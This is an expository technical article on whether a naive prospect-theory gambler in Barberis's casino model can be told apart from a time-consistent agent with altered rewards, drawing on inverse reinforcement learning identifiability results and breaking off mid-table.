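# Observational equivalence between naive prospect-theory gamblers and time-consistent agents with altered rewards

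## The two explanations of a gambler's choices

Economists and computer scientists both try to infer what people want from what they do. This can fail even with perfect data, because two people with different wants and different ways of choosing may act alike. For example, a casino table might offer a gambler a fair coin flip for $10, up to five times in an evening, and let him leave after any flip. On Friday he loses twice, wins once, loses twice more and goes home $30 down when the table closes. On Saturday he wins three flips in a row and leaves $30 up, with two rounds unused.

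One explanation, the weighting account, is that the gambler gives unlikely extreme outcomes more weight than their probabilities warrant and does not foresee that those weights will shift during the evening. On this account, he had planned to quit when behind and keep playing through a winning streak, which is roughly the reverse of what he did. The other explanation, the reward account, is that he did what he had intended all along. He weights outcomes by their probabilities and maximises expected reward, and his rewards favour playing on when he is behind and leaving when he is $30 up. Can any record of when he plays and stops, however long, show which account is correct?

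Both accounts have serious defenders. The prospect-theory account comes from Barberis (2009). *A Model of Casino Gambling* also lists older theories that fit the altered-rewards account. Milton Friedman and Leonard Savage proposed in 1948 that, over some ranges of wealth, each extra dollar adds more utility than the last. John Conlisk proposed in 1993 that people enjoy the gambling itself. Barberis suspects that this enjoyment matters in casinos at least as much as his own mechanism does.

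### How a probability weighter values a gamble

The weighting account rests on cumulative prospect theory, which Tversky and Kahneman (1992), in *Advances in Prospect Theory*, built to describe how people choose among risks. It changes expected utility in two places. Outcomes count as gains or losses from a reference point (here, the money the gambler walked in with), and decision weights replace probabilities. The value function is

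v(x) = x^α for gains, and v(x) = −λ(−x)^α for losses.

With α below 1, each further dollar won or lost matters less than the one before. This pushes the agent towards caution over gains and towards risk over losses: he prefers a sure $500 to an even chance of $1,000, but an even chance of losing $1,000 to a sure loss of $500. A λ above 1 produces loss aversion, meaning that a loss hurts more than an equal gain pleases. The weighting function is

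w(p) = p^δ / (p^δ + (1 − p)^δ)^(1/δ).

At δ = 1 this is just p. Lower values of δ raise small probabilities and depress moderate and large ones.

The agent applies w to cumulative probabilities rather than to each outcome's own probability. To find the decision weight of a gain, he applies w to the probability of doing at least that well and to the probability of doing strictly better, then subtracts the second result from the first. For a loss, he does the same with the probabilities of doing at least that badly and of doing strictly worse. The value of the gamble is the sum of v(x) times the decision weight over all outcomes.

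Tversky and Kahneman illustrate the scheme with a die: an even number pays that many dollars, an odd number costs that many. Their median estimates were α = 0.88, λ = 2.25, and δ = 0.61 for gains and 0.69 for losses. They come from 25 graduate students, so they are better read as typical values than as constants of human nature. Putting them into the die game gives this:

| Outcome | Probability | Decision weight | v(x) | Weight × value |
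|---|---|---|---|---|
| +$6 | 0.167 | 0.239 | 4.84 | 1.16 |
| +$4 | 0.167 | 0.097 | 3.39 | 0.33 |
| +$2 | 0.167 | 0.085 | 1.84 | 0.16 |
| −$1 | 0.167 | 0.105 | −2.25 | −0.24 |
| −$3 | 0.167 | 0.119 | −5.92 | −0.70 |
| −$5 | 0.167 | 0.231 | −9.27 | −2.14 |

All six faces are equally likely, but the agent gives the best and worst outcomes each roughly two to three times the weight of any other. The total is about −1.4, so the agent refuses a game that pays 50 cents on average.

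The gambler knows the die's odds. Barberis stresses that someone who prefers a one-in-a-thousand chance of $5,000 to a sure $5 may know that the chance is one in a thousand. The weights describe how much an outcome counts in his choice. Asking the gambler for the odds therefore can't distinguish the two explanations, because he would answer correctly under either one.

### Why weighting makes plans unstable

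The pair (t, x) denotes the gambler's position after t rounds with net winnings of x stakes. At (4, 4) he has won all four flips, is $40 ahead and has one round left. Barberis uses this position to show that whether the gambler should play the last round depends on when he considers the question.

Before the first flip, the gambler has a 1/32 (0.031) chance of winning all five flips, and with them $50. With the median estimate for gains, w more than triples this probability, to 0.103. At (4, 4), after four wins, the gambler needs one more win to get the same $50. The probability is then 1/2, which w lowers to 0.421.

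To see that this reverses his choice, compare two plans that differ only at (4, 4). Leaving there gives him a 1/16 chance of $40. Playing there splits that into a 1/32 chance of $50 and a 1/32 chance of $30. Every other term is the same in both plans and cancels, so before the first flip he prefers the plan to play if

w(1/32) × [v(50) − v(30)] > w(1/16) × [v(40) − v(30)].

The left side comes to 1.17 and the right to 0.85, so he plans to play. When he actually stands at (4, 4), the probabilities are 16 times larger, and he plays only if

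w(1/2) × [v(50) − v(30)] > w(1) × [v(40) − v(30)].

Now the left side is 4.76 and the right side is 5.75, so he leaves. (Whether someone with these parameters would sit down at a five-round table at all is a separate calculation.) Barberis finds that a gambler who reaches (4, 4) prefers to leave for every α and δ between 0 and 1, while a gambler at the door prefers to plan on playing there for almost all parameter values. The pattern reverses for losses. At the door, a $50 loss is unlikely, so the gambler overweights it and plans to leave before it can happen. Once he is down $40, the chance of a $50 loss is even, so he no longer overweights it and he plays.

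If p replaces w(p), the reversal cannot happen, because the ratio of 1/32 to 1/16 equals the ratio of 1/2 to 1. In general, reaching a position divides the probability of every outcome still possible by the same number. Expected utility is linear in probabilities, so this division does not change the ranking of the remaining options. That is why an expected-utility maximiser's plan coincides with his later choices, as Sarin and Wakker (1998) put it in *Dynamic Choice and NonExpected Utility*. The shape of v does not affect this result. An agent with a kinked, S-shaped value function, a fixed reference point and no probability weighting would also keep to his plans.

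A gambler who weights probabilities could make plans and later choices agree only by giving up most of the weighting. Sarin and Wakker study rank-dependent models, the source of prospect theory's cumulative weights. They require that plans and later choices agree, that each choice ignore risks already past, and that the agent use the same family of models throughout. Under those conditions, a rank-dependent agent can depart from expected utility in at most one stage of a decision, so in at most one of the five stages of the gambler's evening.

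### Naive, sophisticated and time-consistent agents

How a probability weighter handles the conflict between his plan and his later preferences depends on whether he foresees it. A naive agent makes a new best plan at every position and wrongly expects to keep to it. In *Until the Bitter End*, Ebert and Strack state that he stops only if no strategy for continuing has a higher prospect-theory value than leaving with the money he has now. A sophisticated agent foresees that his preferences will change, so he works backwards from the last round, taking his own future choices as given. If he can bind himself, say by leaving his bank card at home, he may instead carry out his original plan.

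The same distinction applies to agents who discount the future non-exponentially. *Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning For Agents With Non-Exponential Discounting* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) gives an example. Buying a gym membership has a reward of −1, exercising has a reward of −16, and the later benefit has a reward of 30. The agent divides a reward by 2 if it is one step away and by 3 if it is two steps away. From home, joining and exercising is worth −1 − 8 + 10 = 1. At the gym, exercising is worth −16 + 15 = −1. The naive agent buys the membership and never exercises, while the sophisticated agent predicts this and does not buy. With exponential discounting the two behave identically, because the plan that is best at home is still best at the gym.

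The reward account relies on a third type of agent, the time-consistent expected-utility agent, who maximises expected total reward using the true probabilities. He follows his plan because his preferences at different times never conflict. A sophisticated probability weighter also does what he expects to do, so keeping to a plan does not prove that an agent maximises expected utility.

The time-consistent agent's behaviour follows from the Bellman equation, the standard tool for sequential choice, which Rawat and Rust (2026), in *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, give in general form. For the gambler, without discounting, it becomes

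V(t, x) = the larger of r(t, x, leave) and r(t, x, play) + ½V(t+1, x+1) + ½V(t+1, x−1).

Here r is the reward for taking an action at a position, and V is the highest total reward he can expect from that position on. He must leave after round five, so the final values of V are known and the earlier ones can be computed by working backwards.

The range of behavior this agent can produce depends on what r may contain. A reward on final winnings depends only on the money x he holds when he leaves. Playing earns nothing in itself, and leaving with x earns the same u(x) in every round, as in Friedman and Savage's theory. A round-by-round reward may depend on the round, the current winnings and the choice to play or leave. It can therefore include Conlisk's pleasure in gambling, and much stranger tastes, such as a special dislike of leaving in round three while $10 down. Allowing r to depend on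 more things makes the weighter easier to imitate, but the imitation then proves less. Anyone claiming that the two accounts fit the same record therefore has to specify the kind of reward.

### What a record can contain

A claim of observational equivalence must also specify a kind of data. Two models are observationally equivalent for a kind of data if both predict exactly the same data of that kind. *The Identification Zoo* (Lewbel 2018), a survey of how economists use such terms, starts from what an analyst could learn from unlimited amounts of the data in question. If two models are equivalent in this sense, observing more gambling of the same kind will not help tell them apart.

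Data on a gambler can record his path or his stopping rule. His path consists of the positions he reached and the choices he made there, while his stopping rule lists what he would do at every position, including those he never reaches. A five-round evening has 15 positions at which he may have to choose. Friday's path shows his choices at five of them and Saturday's at four, which makes eight in total because both paths start at (0, 0). Further evenings can fill in most of the rest, but not (4, 4), which he never reaches because he always leaves at (3, 3). Two models could therefore predict different choices at (4, 4) and still be equivalent on paths, however many evenings are observed.

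Neither kind of data includes what the gambler intended when he walked in. This omission matters because the two accounts differ most about his intention. Only the naive weighter expected to behave differently from how he did.

The same difficulty arises in inverse reinforcement learning, which infers an agent's rewards from its behaviour. *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026) states that if two rewards lead to the same behaviour and the same distribution of paths, no estimator that uses only those data can tell them apart. That result assumes a fixed way of choosing and varies only the reward. The gambler's case is harder because his way of choosing is also in doubt, and behaviour alone cannot separate it from his values without further assumptions.

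### Why the answer matters

Either account can summarise the gambler's choices on Friday and Saturday, but the two may give different predictions for a new game. Suppose he is offered a one-in-a-thousand chance of $5,000 or a sure $5. With the median estimates, the weighting account predicts that he will strongly prefer the long shot, though Tversky and Kahneman warn that people may also neglect very small probabilities. The reward account's prediction depends on which reward explains his earlier choices. If he kept playing because he enjoyed fighting back from a loss, the long shot doesn't offer that pleasure. If he kept playing because his utility of money climbs steeply at large sums, he may strongly prefer the long shot. Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, show more generally that a reward that reproduces behaviour in one setting is not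 enough to predict behaviour in a changed one, which requires knowing the agent's actual reward.

The two explanations also differ on what would help him. Suppose the casino closed his account as soon as he fell $10 behind. If he is a naive weighter who planned to quit when losing, the limit gives him something close to the evening he wanted when he walked in. If he is a time-consistent agent with unusual rewards, it can only take away rounds he had good reason to play. Even on the weighting explanation, calling the limit a help means favouring what he wanted on arrival over what he wants once he is $10 down. Barberis mentions one defence of this, that the gambler's later choice is mistaken because it ignores risks he has already borne. Someone who thinks past risks should not count will find that defence weak.

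## Computing what a naive probability weighter does in a casino

The weighting account predicts a choice at each of the 15 positions in a five-round evening. Computing these choices from the gambler's preferences requires a model of the casino and a fair amount of arithmetic. His preferences turn out to affect his plans much more than his actual play.

### The casino and the procedure

Barberis models an evening of up to T fair coin flips, with T set at 5 in most of his calculations. A gambler who declines the first flip never enters, and one still playing after round T has to leave because of tiredness or work the next day.

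The gambler judges each plan by his total winnings when he leaves, and his reference point does not change during the evening. Barberis defends this choice by noting that people ask a friend back from a casino how much he won that night, not how much he won at each game or over the whole year. The size of the stake does not affect which plan the gambler prefers, because multiplying every outcome by ten multiplies the values of all plans by a common factor. The calculations below therefore measure money in units of the stake, with v(1) = 1.

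A plan assigns "play" or "leave" to every position the gambler could still reach. At each position the naive gambler does the following:

1. He lists all the plans still open to him.
2. For each plan he works out the probability of every final outcome, and from these the plan's prospect-theory value.
3. He plays if the best plan that starts with playing is worth more than leaving now. Otherwise he leaves.
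4. If he plays, he starts again from step 1 at the next position, and his earlier plan has no hold on him.

So the naive gambler carries out only the first step of each plan. *When to Quit Gambling, if You Must!* (Hu, Obłój and Zhou, 2021) describes his behaviour as a combination of many optimal plans, with one round taken from each. Together, these rounds form a complete stopping rule, though he never chose it as a whole.

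### One decision in full

Barberis's main example has α = 0.95, δ = 0.5 and λ = 1.5. Compared with Tversky and Kahneman's median subject, this gambler weights probabilities more heavily and minds losses less. At δ = 0.5 the weighting function simplifies to

w(p) = √p / (1 + 2√(p(1 − p))),

which gives w(1/8) = 0.213, w(1/4) = 0.268 and w(1/2) = 0.354.

Suppose he has won the first two flips and stands at (2, 2). Leaving is worth v(2) = 1.932. Of the seventeen plans that begin with playing, the best is to leave if the next flip loses and play again at (3, 3) if it wins. The plan from there is to leave after a loss, which brings him back to two stakes ahead, and to play the last round after a win. It produces +5 with probability 1/8, +3 with probability 1/8, +2 with probability 1/4 and +1 with probability 1/2.

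Since every outcome is a gain, one can add up the value step by step, weighting each improvement by the probability of doing at least that well:

v(1) + w(1/2)[v(2) − v(1)] + w(1/4)[v(3) − v(2)] + w(1/8)[v(5) − v(3)]
= 1 + 0.3295 + 0.2432 + 0.3775 = 1.950.

He plays, but the plan beats leaving by less than 1%. It appeals to him because of the last term, the one-in-eight chance of ending with five stakes, which he weights at more than one in five. The plan also guarantees him at least one stake, which matters because w falls steeply just below certainty. Plans that risk leaving him with nothing do much worse.

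### Why he cannot work backwards

Backward induction, which works back from the last round, solves the time-consistent agent's problem because his value of playing is the average of what he can expect after a win and after a loss. In *General Stopping Behaviors of Naïve and Non-Committed Sophisticated Agents*, Huang, Nguyen-Huu and Zhou (2019) attribute the agreement between plans and later choices to this property, the tower rule for expectations.

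Decision weights don't multiply the way probabilities do. Two wins in a row have probability 1/4, and w(1/4) is 0.268, but w(1/2) × w(1/2) is 0.125. So (4, 4) has no single value that the gambler could use when evaluating earlier rounds.

Backward induction gives the solution for a sophisticated agent, who correctly predicts his later choices. Two rounds from the end, the gambler will in fact leave at both (3, 3) and (3, 1). If he knew this at (2, 2), he would see playing as an even chance of +3 or +1, worth 1.650, and would leave, which is worth 1.932. By the same reasoning at earlier rounds, he would leave after the first flip whatever its result. A single flip is worth −0.177 to him, so he would never enter. Jin and Yang (2026) draw this distinction in general terms in *General Optimal Stopping without Time Consistency*. The naive agent compares leaving with every later stopping time,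 whereas backward induction compares it only with the one his later selves will choose.

The remaining option is to check each plan individually. When the gambler enters the casino, there are 2¹⁵ = 32,768 ways to choose between betting and stopping at each of the 15 positions, although many lead to the same behavior, such as all those that decline the first flip.

### The whole evening

Repeating the calculation at every position gives the gambler's stopping rule:

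| Position | Value of leaving | Best plan that plays | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | 0 | 0.337 | play |
| (1, 1) | 1 | 1.103 | play |
| (1, −1) | −1.5 | −0.641 | play |
| (2, 2) | 1.932 | 1.950 | play |
| (2, 0) | 0 | 0.129 | play |
| (2, −2) | −2.898 | −1.740 | play |
| (3, 3) | 2.840 | 2.728 | leave |
| (3, 1) | 1 | 0.846 | leave |
| (3, −1) | −1.5 | −0.922 | play |
| (3, −3) | −4.259 | −3.254 | play |
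| (4, 4) | 3.732 | 3.467 | leave |
| (4, 2) | 1.932 | 1.650 | leave |
| (4, 0) | 0 | −0.177 | leave |
| (4, −2) | −2.898 | −2.476 | play |
| (4, −4) | −5.598 | −5.200 | play |

He enters and keeps playing at every position through round 2. After round 3, he leaves if he is ahead. If he is behind, he keeps playing until the casino closes, unless he is back to even after round 4. These choices match Barberis's solution. The gambler who went home $30 down on Friday and $30 up on Saturday was following this rule.

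His plan at the door was very different. He meant to leave if he lost the first flip. If he won it, he would play until closing time or until his winnings were gone, whichever came first. The two rules lead to these distributions of final winnings:

| Final winnings | Probability under the entry plan | Probability under actual play |
|---|---|---|
| +5 | 1/32 | 0 |
| +3 | 3/32 | 4/32 |
| +1 | 2/32 | 12/32 |
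| 0 | 10/32 | 6/32 |
| −1 | 16/32 | 4/32 |
| −3 | 0 | 5/32 |
| −5 | 0 | 1/32 |

The planned and actual distributions of winnings both average zero because the coin is fair. The planned one has a small maximum loss and a long upper tail. A probability weighter overweights the small chance of a large win, which is why a loss-averse gambler accepts a series of bets he would refuse one at a time. The actual distribution has a long lower tail instead. On entering the casino, he would value the planned distribution at 0.337 and the actual one at −0.710, so he would have stayed out had he known how he would play. He plays an average of 3.8 rounds, compared with the 2.2 he planned.

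He keeps revising his plan through the evening. At (2, 2) he plays because he expects to play again at (3, 3), but when he reaches (3, 3) he leaves. At (3, −1) his best plan is to play the last round if he gets back to even and to leave if he falls to −2, but he then leaves at even and plays at −2.

### How little the preferences matter

Barberis repeated the calculation for 8,000 parameter triples, since the result for a single triple might not be typical. The triples combine 20 equally spaced values each of α (from 0 to 1), δ (from 0.3 to 1) and λ (from 1 to 4). He classified each strategy by comparing the gambler's expected time in the casino when the gambler ends up winning and when the gambler ends up losing. The expected time is shorter for wins in a gain-exit strategy and shorter for losses in a loss-exit strategy.

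The naive gambler enters for 1,813 of the 8,000 triples. For 1,021 of these he arrives with a loss-exit plan, and for the other 792 with a gain-exit plan. Once inside, he follows a gain-exit strategy in all 1,813 cases. The label is coarse, but the agreement goes further than the label: Barberis reports that his play either matches the rule in the first table exactly or differs from it at a very small number of positions. (The sophisticated agent who cannot bind himself enters for only 753 triples, also with a gain-exit strategy.)

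These counts cover a grid of parameter values and don't measure how common each kind of gambler is. For example, Tversky and Kahneman's median subject is not among those who enter. Barberis shows that 26 rounds would be enough for him to enter if δ is 0.65 for both gains and losses.

Why does such a variety of preferences lead to nearly the same play? The two-round casino shows it most cleanly. After a win, leaving is worth 1 and playing is worth 2^α × w(1/2). Since w(1/2) is never more than a half and 2^α is below 2 when α is below 1, playing is worth less than 1 and the gambler leaves. After a loss the same two numbers appear multiplied by −λ, which reverses the ranking, and he plays. Everyone who enters therefore behaves identically. The preferences decide only whether he enters and what he intends, through the quantity

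K = 2^α × w(1/4) / w(1/2).

If K exceeds λ, he enters planning to quit after a loss. If K is below 1/λ, he enters planning to quit after a win. In between, he stays out. (The gambler of the worked example has K = 1.464 against λ = 1.5, so he would narrowly decline.)

Hu and colleagues extend part of this argument to any number of rounds. For a broad class of weighting functions that includes Tversky and Kahneman's, a naive gambler with one round left leaves if he is ahead and plays if he is behind. He also plays if he is behind with several rounds left, because he can flip once more and then leave, which he already prefers to leaving now. Loss aversion also makes him leave if he is even with one round left.

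In the five-round casino, these arguments determine the choice at ten of the 15 positions for any gambler who enters, provided α lies strictly between 0 and 1 and λ is above 1. The ten are the entrance, the six positions where he is behind, and the three after round 4 where he is even or ahead. His choice can depend on his preferences only at the other five: (1, 1), (2, 0), (2, 2), (3, 1) and (3, 3). Even there the effect is weak. In the worked example, lowering α from 0.95 to 0.90 changes only his choice at (2, 2), where he now leaves.

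So we could learn little about this gambler's α, δ or λ from a long record of his evenings, and perhaps not even that he weights probabilities. Barberis notes that an agent with α = 0.5, λ = 1.2 and no weighting (δ = 1) also enters with a gain-exit plan. This agent does exactly what he planned, and his rule differs from the one in the first table only at (1, 1) and (2, 2), where he leaves.

This uniformity makes the weighting account, at least in this form, easy to contradict. A naive gambler with these preferences never chooses to leave while he is behind, so if a gambler does so even once, that is evidence against the model for every parameter value in the range just described. Plans vary much more than play, so a gambler's stated intentions on arrival are more informative about his preferences than his later choices. In experiments that ask for plans in advance, people have gambled more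 than they intended after an early loss.

### Longer evenings and coin tosses

Exhaustive search over plans quickly becomes impractical as the number of rounds grows. On Hu and colleagues' desktop computer, it took 39 seconds for five rounds and 27 hours for seven, and they estimated 300 days for eight. They instead search over distributions of final winnings. They prove which distributions a gambler can reach within T rounds, find the best of these, and then construct a stopping rule that yields it. This method took 29 minutes for twenty rounds.

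The method requires that the gambler be able to toss a biased coin when deciding whether to stay. This is partly a mathematical convenience, but a probability weighter can also benefit from randomising. For an expected-utility maximiser, a random mixture of two plans is worth the average of the two, so it can never beat the better one. A probability weighter sometimes prefers the mixture to either plan, because the coin creates small probabilities that he overweights. *Path-Dependent and Randomized Strategies in Barberis’ Casino Gambling Model* shows that randomising can improve on Barberis's plans, and that basing decisions on the history of wins and losses is a kind of randomisation.

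In the worked example, the coin hardly matters. The entry plan's value rises from 0.33694 to 0.33696, and the gambler's actual play changes only at (2, 0), where he now leaves with probability 0.179. The coin matters more for the decision to enter. Tversky and Kahneman estimate stronger probability weighting for gains than for losses, and with their values a gambler who can toss a suitably biased coin will enter even for a single round. If δ is 0.65 for both gains and losses, he enters only if he can play at least 25 rounds, close to Barberis's 26. Predictions about who enters a casino are therefore a good deal more sensitive to these assumptions than predictions about what gamblers do inside.

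Hu and colleagues computed the gambler's behaviour over longer evenings of ten rounds, for four combinations of α and δ with λ = 1.5. With both parameters at 0.95, he stays out. In the other three cases he enters, plays a gain-exit strategy and never leaves while behind. The details vary between these cases; with α and δ both at 0.5, for example, he leaves as soon as he is one stake ahead. They report the same gain-exit behaviour for 20 rounds. In the published version, *A Casino Gambling Model Under Cumulative Prospect Theory* (2023), Hu, Obłój and Zhou conclude that Barberis's findings hold for much longer evenings than he studied.

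### Other kinds of naive stopping

Naivety alone does not produce this pattern. Huang and colleagues extend the definition of a naive agent to any process and any objective. They add that if there is no best plan because every plan can be improved on, the agent continues. They apply this definition to an investor deciding when to sell an asset whose price moves continuously. His payoffs are never negative, so loss aversion plays no part.

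Some of these investors never sell. Suppose the price has no tendency to rise or fall, the payoff equals the price, and the weighting function is w(p) = exp(−(ln p)²). The chance of the price ever reaching a higher target is then the current price divided by the target, and the best plan is to sell at about 1.65 times the current price. The investor recalculates as the price moves, so his target is always about 1.65 times the current price and he never reaches it. Ebert and Strack's theorem that naive prospect-theory gamblers never stop describes similar behaviour, but it requires arbitrarily small bets, which Barberis's fixed stake rules out.

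Other weighting functions give different results. An investor who underweights the chance of good outcomes throughout may sell immediately. Huang and colleagues also construct a case in which a naive investor waits for the price to reach a fixed level and then sells, as a sophisticated one would. The near-uniform play in Barberis's casino therefore depends on the shape of the weighting function, a payoff that treats gains and losses differently, and the gambler's failure to foresee his own choices.

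## Building a time-consistent agent that makes the same choices

The naive gambler's rule covers all 15 positions of a five-round evening. A time-consistent expected-utility agent can follow any such rule if his rewards can come round by round. If his rewards can depend only on his final winnings, he can follow some rules but not others, and a set of linear inequalities determines which.

### Rewards for each round and position

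Take a game of T rounds and any deterministic stopping rule, meaning one that gives a definite choice at every position. Now give the agent these rewards:

- 0 for leaving, whenever he leaves
- +1 for playing at a position where the rule plays
- −(T + 1) for playing at a position where the rule leaves

The given rule is then the agent's only optimal rule. To prove this, let V(t, x) be the highest total reward he can expect from position (t, x) on. We will show that V(t, x) always lies between 0 and T − t. This is true after round T, when he has to leave and gets 0.

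Suppose the claim is true after t + 1 rounds, so every position he can reach with the next flip has a value between 0 and T − t − 1. If the rule is to play at (t, x), playing earns him at least 1 and at most T − t, which is better than the 0 he gets by leaving. If the rule is to leave, playing earns him at most −(T + 1) + (T − t − 1) = −(t + 2), which is negative, so he leaves. In both cases he strictly prefers the rule's choice, and V(t, x) is between 0 and T − t. Repeating this step back to round 0 covers every position, including those he never reaches.

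The proof does not require a fair coin, because a weighted average of two numbers lies between them whatever the weights. In the five-round casino, the agent receives a reward of 1 for taking a flip the naive gambler would accept and −6 for taking one he would refuse. Entering is worth 3.8 to the agent, which is the number of rounds the agent expects to play.

The construction works only if the gambler's rule is deterministic, because an expected-utility agent randomises only when he is indifferent, and then every other choice at that position is optimal too. Hu and colleagues' gambler, who could toss a biased coin, left at (2, 0) with probability 0.179. Altered rewards can make that probability optimal for the agent, but not uniquely optimal.

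This recipe gives one reward out of a very large set. Lindner, Krause and Ramponi (2022), in *Active Exploration for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, extended an earlier formula for the whole set to problems with a fixed number of rounds, and Metelli, Lazzati and Restelli (2023), in *Towards Theoretical Understanding of Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, restate it. For the gambler it works as follows. Choose any number V(t, x) for each position and any non-negative penalty A(t, x). Then set

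r(t, x, leave) = V(t, x)
r(t, x, play) = V(t, x) − ½V(t+1, x+1) − ½V(t+1, x−1)

and subtract A(t, x) from whichever of the two the rule rejects. Every reward that makes the rule optimal has this form, and if all the penalties are above zero, the rule is the only optimal one.

The five-round casino has 36 rewards to set, two at each of the 15 positions and one for each of the six possible results after round five. The formula has 36 free numbers, of which 21 can take any value and 15 (the penalties) only have to be non-negative. So even with a complete stopping rule, all an analyst can learn about the rewards is the signs of 15 numbers.

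### Why this reward explains nothing

The construction copies the gambler's choices into the rewards and then recovers the same choices from them. It would work just as well for a gambler who leaves only when he is exactly two stakes behind, or for any other of the 32,768 ways to choose between staying and leaving at the 15 positions. Because it fits all of them, its fit to this gambler is no evidence for it. It also makes no prediction for a sixth round, because the table of rewards stops at the fifth. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, use a similar construction, with a reward of 1 for whatever the agent does and 0 for anything else, as an example of a degenerate explanation.

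The construction shows that if rewards can be anything, the weighting account and the reward account are observationally equivalent, even on complete stopping rules. To reject the reward account based on observed play, one has to specify which rewards are too implausible to allow.

In a more natural version, the agent values his winnings at face value, so that leaving with x is worth x, and also gets some enjoyment e(t, x) from each flip. This enjoyment can be negative if the flip is tedious or frightening. Because the coin is fair, playing on doesn't change the money he expects to leave with, so his choices depend only on the enjoyment. Setting e to 1 where the gambler plays and −6 where he leaves reproduces the rule exactly as before. This is Conlisk's idea that people like gambling itself, except that here the liking can vary by position. But if the enjoyment can vary without limit, the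 enjoyment table is as arbitrary as the reward table.

An obvious restriction is to let enjoyment depend on how far ahead or behind the agent is, but not on the round. In a casino with a fair coin, this turns out to be the same thing as a reward on final winnings. An agent with reward u on final winnings who flips at x and then leaves gains, on average,

e(x) = ½u(x+1) + ½u(x−1) − u(x).

These gains add up over an evening to the expected final value of u minus u(0). An agent who values money at face value and enjoys each flip by e(x) therefore ranks all stopping rules as the agent with reward u does. Conversely, any list of enjoyments for winnings from −4 to +4 stakes yields a matching u. So a gambler whose utility of money curves upwards in places, like Friedman and Savage's, would play identically here to one who enjoys flips at those levels of winnings.

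### The test for rewards on final winnings

A reward on final winnings has only 11 numbers, u(−5) to u(5), which must account for choices at 15 positions. Lazzati and Metelli (2024), in *Learning Utilities from Demonstrations in Markov Decision Processes*, study the same kind of reward in a more general setting. The analyst knows what each step pays and infers the agent's utility for the total. In a small check of whether totals matter, they asked 15 members of their lab what they would do at each stage of a five-stage problem, given the money collected so far. Ten gave answers that depended on that money, which most inverse reinforcement learning models do not allow.

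The test for the gambler works because the value of following a fixed stopping rule is linear in the unknown rewards. The rule determines the probability of each final result, and its value is the sum of each probability times the reward for that result. At each position, the gambler can either leave now or play this round and follow the rule afterwards. The option the rule prescribes must have the higher value, which gives one linear inequality per position.

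At (2, 2), for instance, the naive gambler plays and would then leave after either result, so the agent must satisfy

u(3) + u(1) > 2u(2).

At the entrance, the inequality uses the distribution of the gambler's actual winnings from the previous section:

4u(3) + 12u(1) + 6u(0) + 4u(−1) + 5u(−3) + u(−5) > 32u(0).

We only need to check one change of choice at a time. If the last-round inequalities hold, the rule's choices are the agent's best choices in that round, so the values used one round earlier are correct. The same argument then applies to each earlier round, back to the entrance.

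This is the gambler's version of a result that Ng and Russell (2000), in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, established near the start of the field. They characterised all the rewards for which a given policy (a rule assigning an action to every state) is optimal. Their setting has no last round and discounts the future by a factor γ. Komanduru and Honorio (2019), in *On the Correctness and Sample Complexity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, restate the condition. If the policy always takes action a₁, it is optimal for reward R exactly when

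(P_a₁(i) − P_a(i)) (I − γP_a₁)⁻¹ R ≥ 0

for every state i and every other action a. Here P_a₁ is the matrix of transition probabilities under a₁, P_a₁(i) and P_a(i) list the probabilities of the next state when the agent takes each action in state i, and I is the identity matrix. The product (I − γP_a₁)⁻¹R is the value of following the policy from each state. The whole expression therefore compares doing what the policy prescribes now with doing something else once and then returning to the policy, which is the same comparison the gambler's inequalities make.

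#### Ties

The inequalities must be strict, because otherwise a reward that leaves the agent indifferent would pass the test whatever he chose. Komanduru and Honorio point out that a reward of zero everywhere makes every policy optimal. Valuing money at face value has the same effect in the casino, though less obviously. With u(x) = x and a fair coin, the agent is indifferent at every position, so any record of his choices is consistent with his preferences.

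Problems fall into three kinds: those where no non-zero reward makes the given policy optimal, those where some non-zero reward does but only in a tie with other policies, and those where some reward makes it strictly optimal. To find out whether the gambler's rule is of the last kind, an analyst can use a linear programme, which maximises a linear quantity under linear constraints. She fixes a scale for u, requires every inequality to hold by a margin β, and makes β as large as possible. If the largest β is above zero, a strict match exists. Ng and Russell also used a linear programme, to look for rewards under which the observed policy beats the next-best action by a lot, with a penalty for large rewards. That picks one reward out of many, but not necessarily the one the agent has.

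Small changes in the odds also break ties. If the coin is slightly better than fair, an agent who values money at face value plays every round, and if it is slightly worse, he never enters. Metelli and colleagues find a similar sensitivity more generally when rewards are restricted in common ways, such as being required to be the same in every round. A small change in the transition probabilities can then change the set of compatible rewards abruptly. If rewards can vary freely from round to round, the set changes only a little.

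#### Positions he never reaches

Some of the inequalities are incomplete when the analyst has only a record of paths. The naive gambler leaves at (3, 3) and (3, 1), so he never reaches (4, 4) or (4, 2). For the agent to leave at (3, 3), leaving has to be worth more than playing, and the value of playing depends on what he would do at (4, 4) and (4, 2). The analyst can try each combination of choices at those two positions, which gives four sets of inequalities. The agent matches the record if at least one set has a solution. The two sets in which he leaves at (4, 2) have none, because leaving there contradicts playing at (2, 2). The two in which he plays at (4, 2) both have solutions.

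One could be stricter and accept only rewards that work whatever the agent would do at unreached positions. *Reward Compatibility* (2025) notes that earlier definitions of the set of compatible rewards assumed the agent's choice was known at every state and stage. *Offline Inverse RL* (2024) shows that if each stage has at least one unreached state, only rewards of a trivial form meet this stricter standard. In the casino, the standard would require the agent to be indifferent at both (4, 4) and (4, 2), and there is no reason to think he is.

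### Rewards that match the naive gambler

These rewards solve the inequalities for the naive gambler with α = 0.95, δ = 0.5 and λ = 1.5:

| Final winnings | −5 | −4 | −3 | −2 | −1 | 0 | +1 | +2 | +3 | +4 | +5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reward | −1.9 | −1.8 | −1.6 | −1.4 | −1.1 | 0 | 1 | 1.8 | 2.8 | 3.5 | 4.1 |

Backward induction confirms the match. The value of playing is the average value of the two positions it can lead to, and each position is worth as much as the better of its two options.

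| Position | Leaving | Playing | Agent's choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| (4, 4), never reached | 3.5 | 3.45 | leave |
| (4, 2), never reached | 1.8 | 1.9 | play |
| (4, 0) | 0 | −0.05 | leave |
| (4, −2) | −1.4 | −1.35 | play |
| (4, −4) | −1.8 | −1.75 | play |
| (3, 3) | 2.8 | 2.7 | leave |
| (3, 1) | 1 | 0.95 | leave |
| (3, −1) | −1.1 | −0.675 | play |
| (3, −3) | −1.6 | −1.55 | play |
| (2, 2) | 1.8 | 1.9 | play |
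| (2, 0) | 0 | 0.163 | play |
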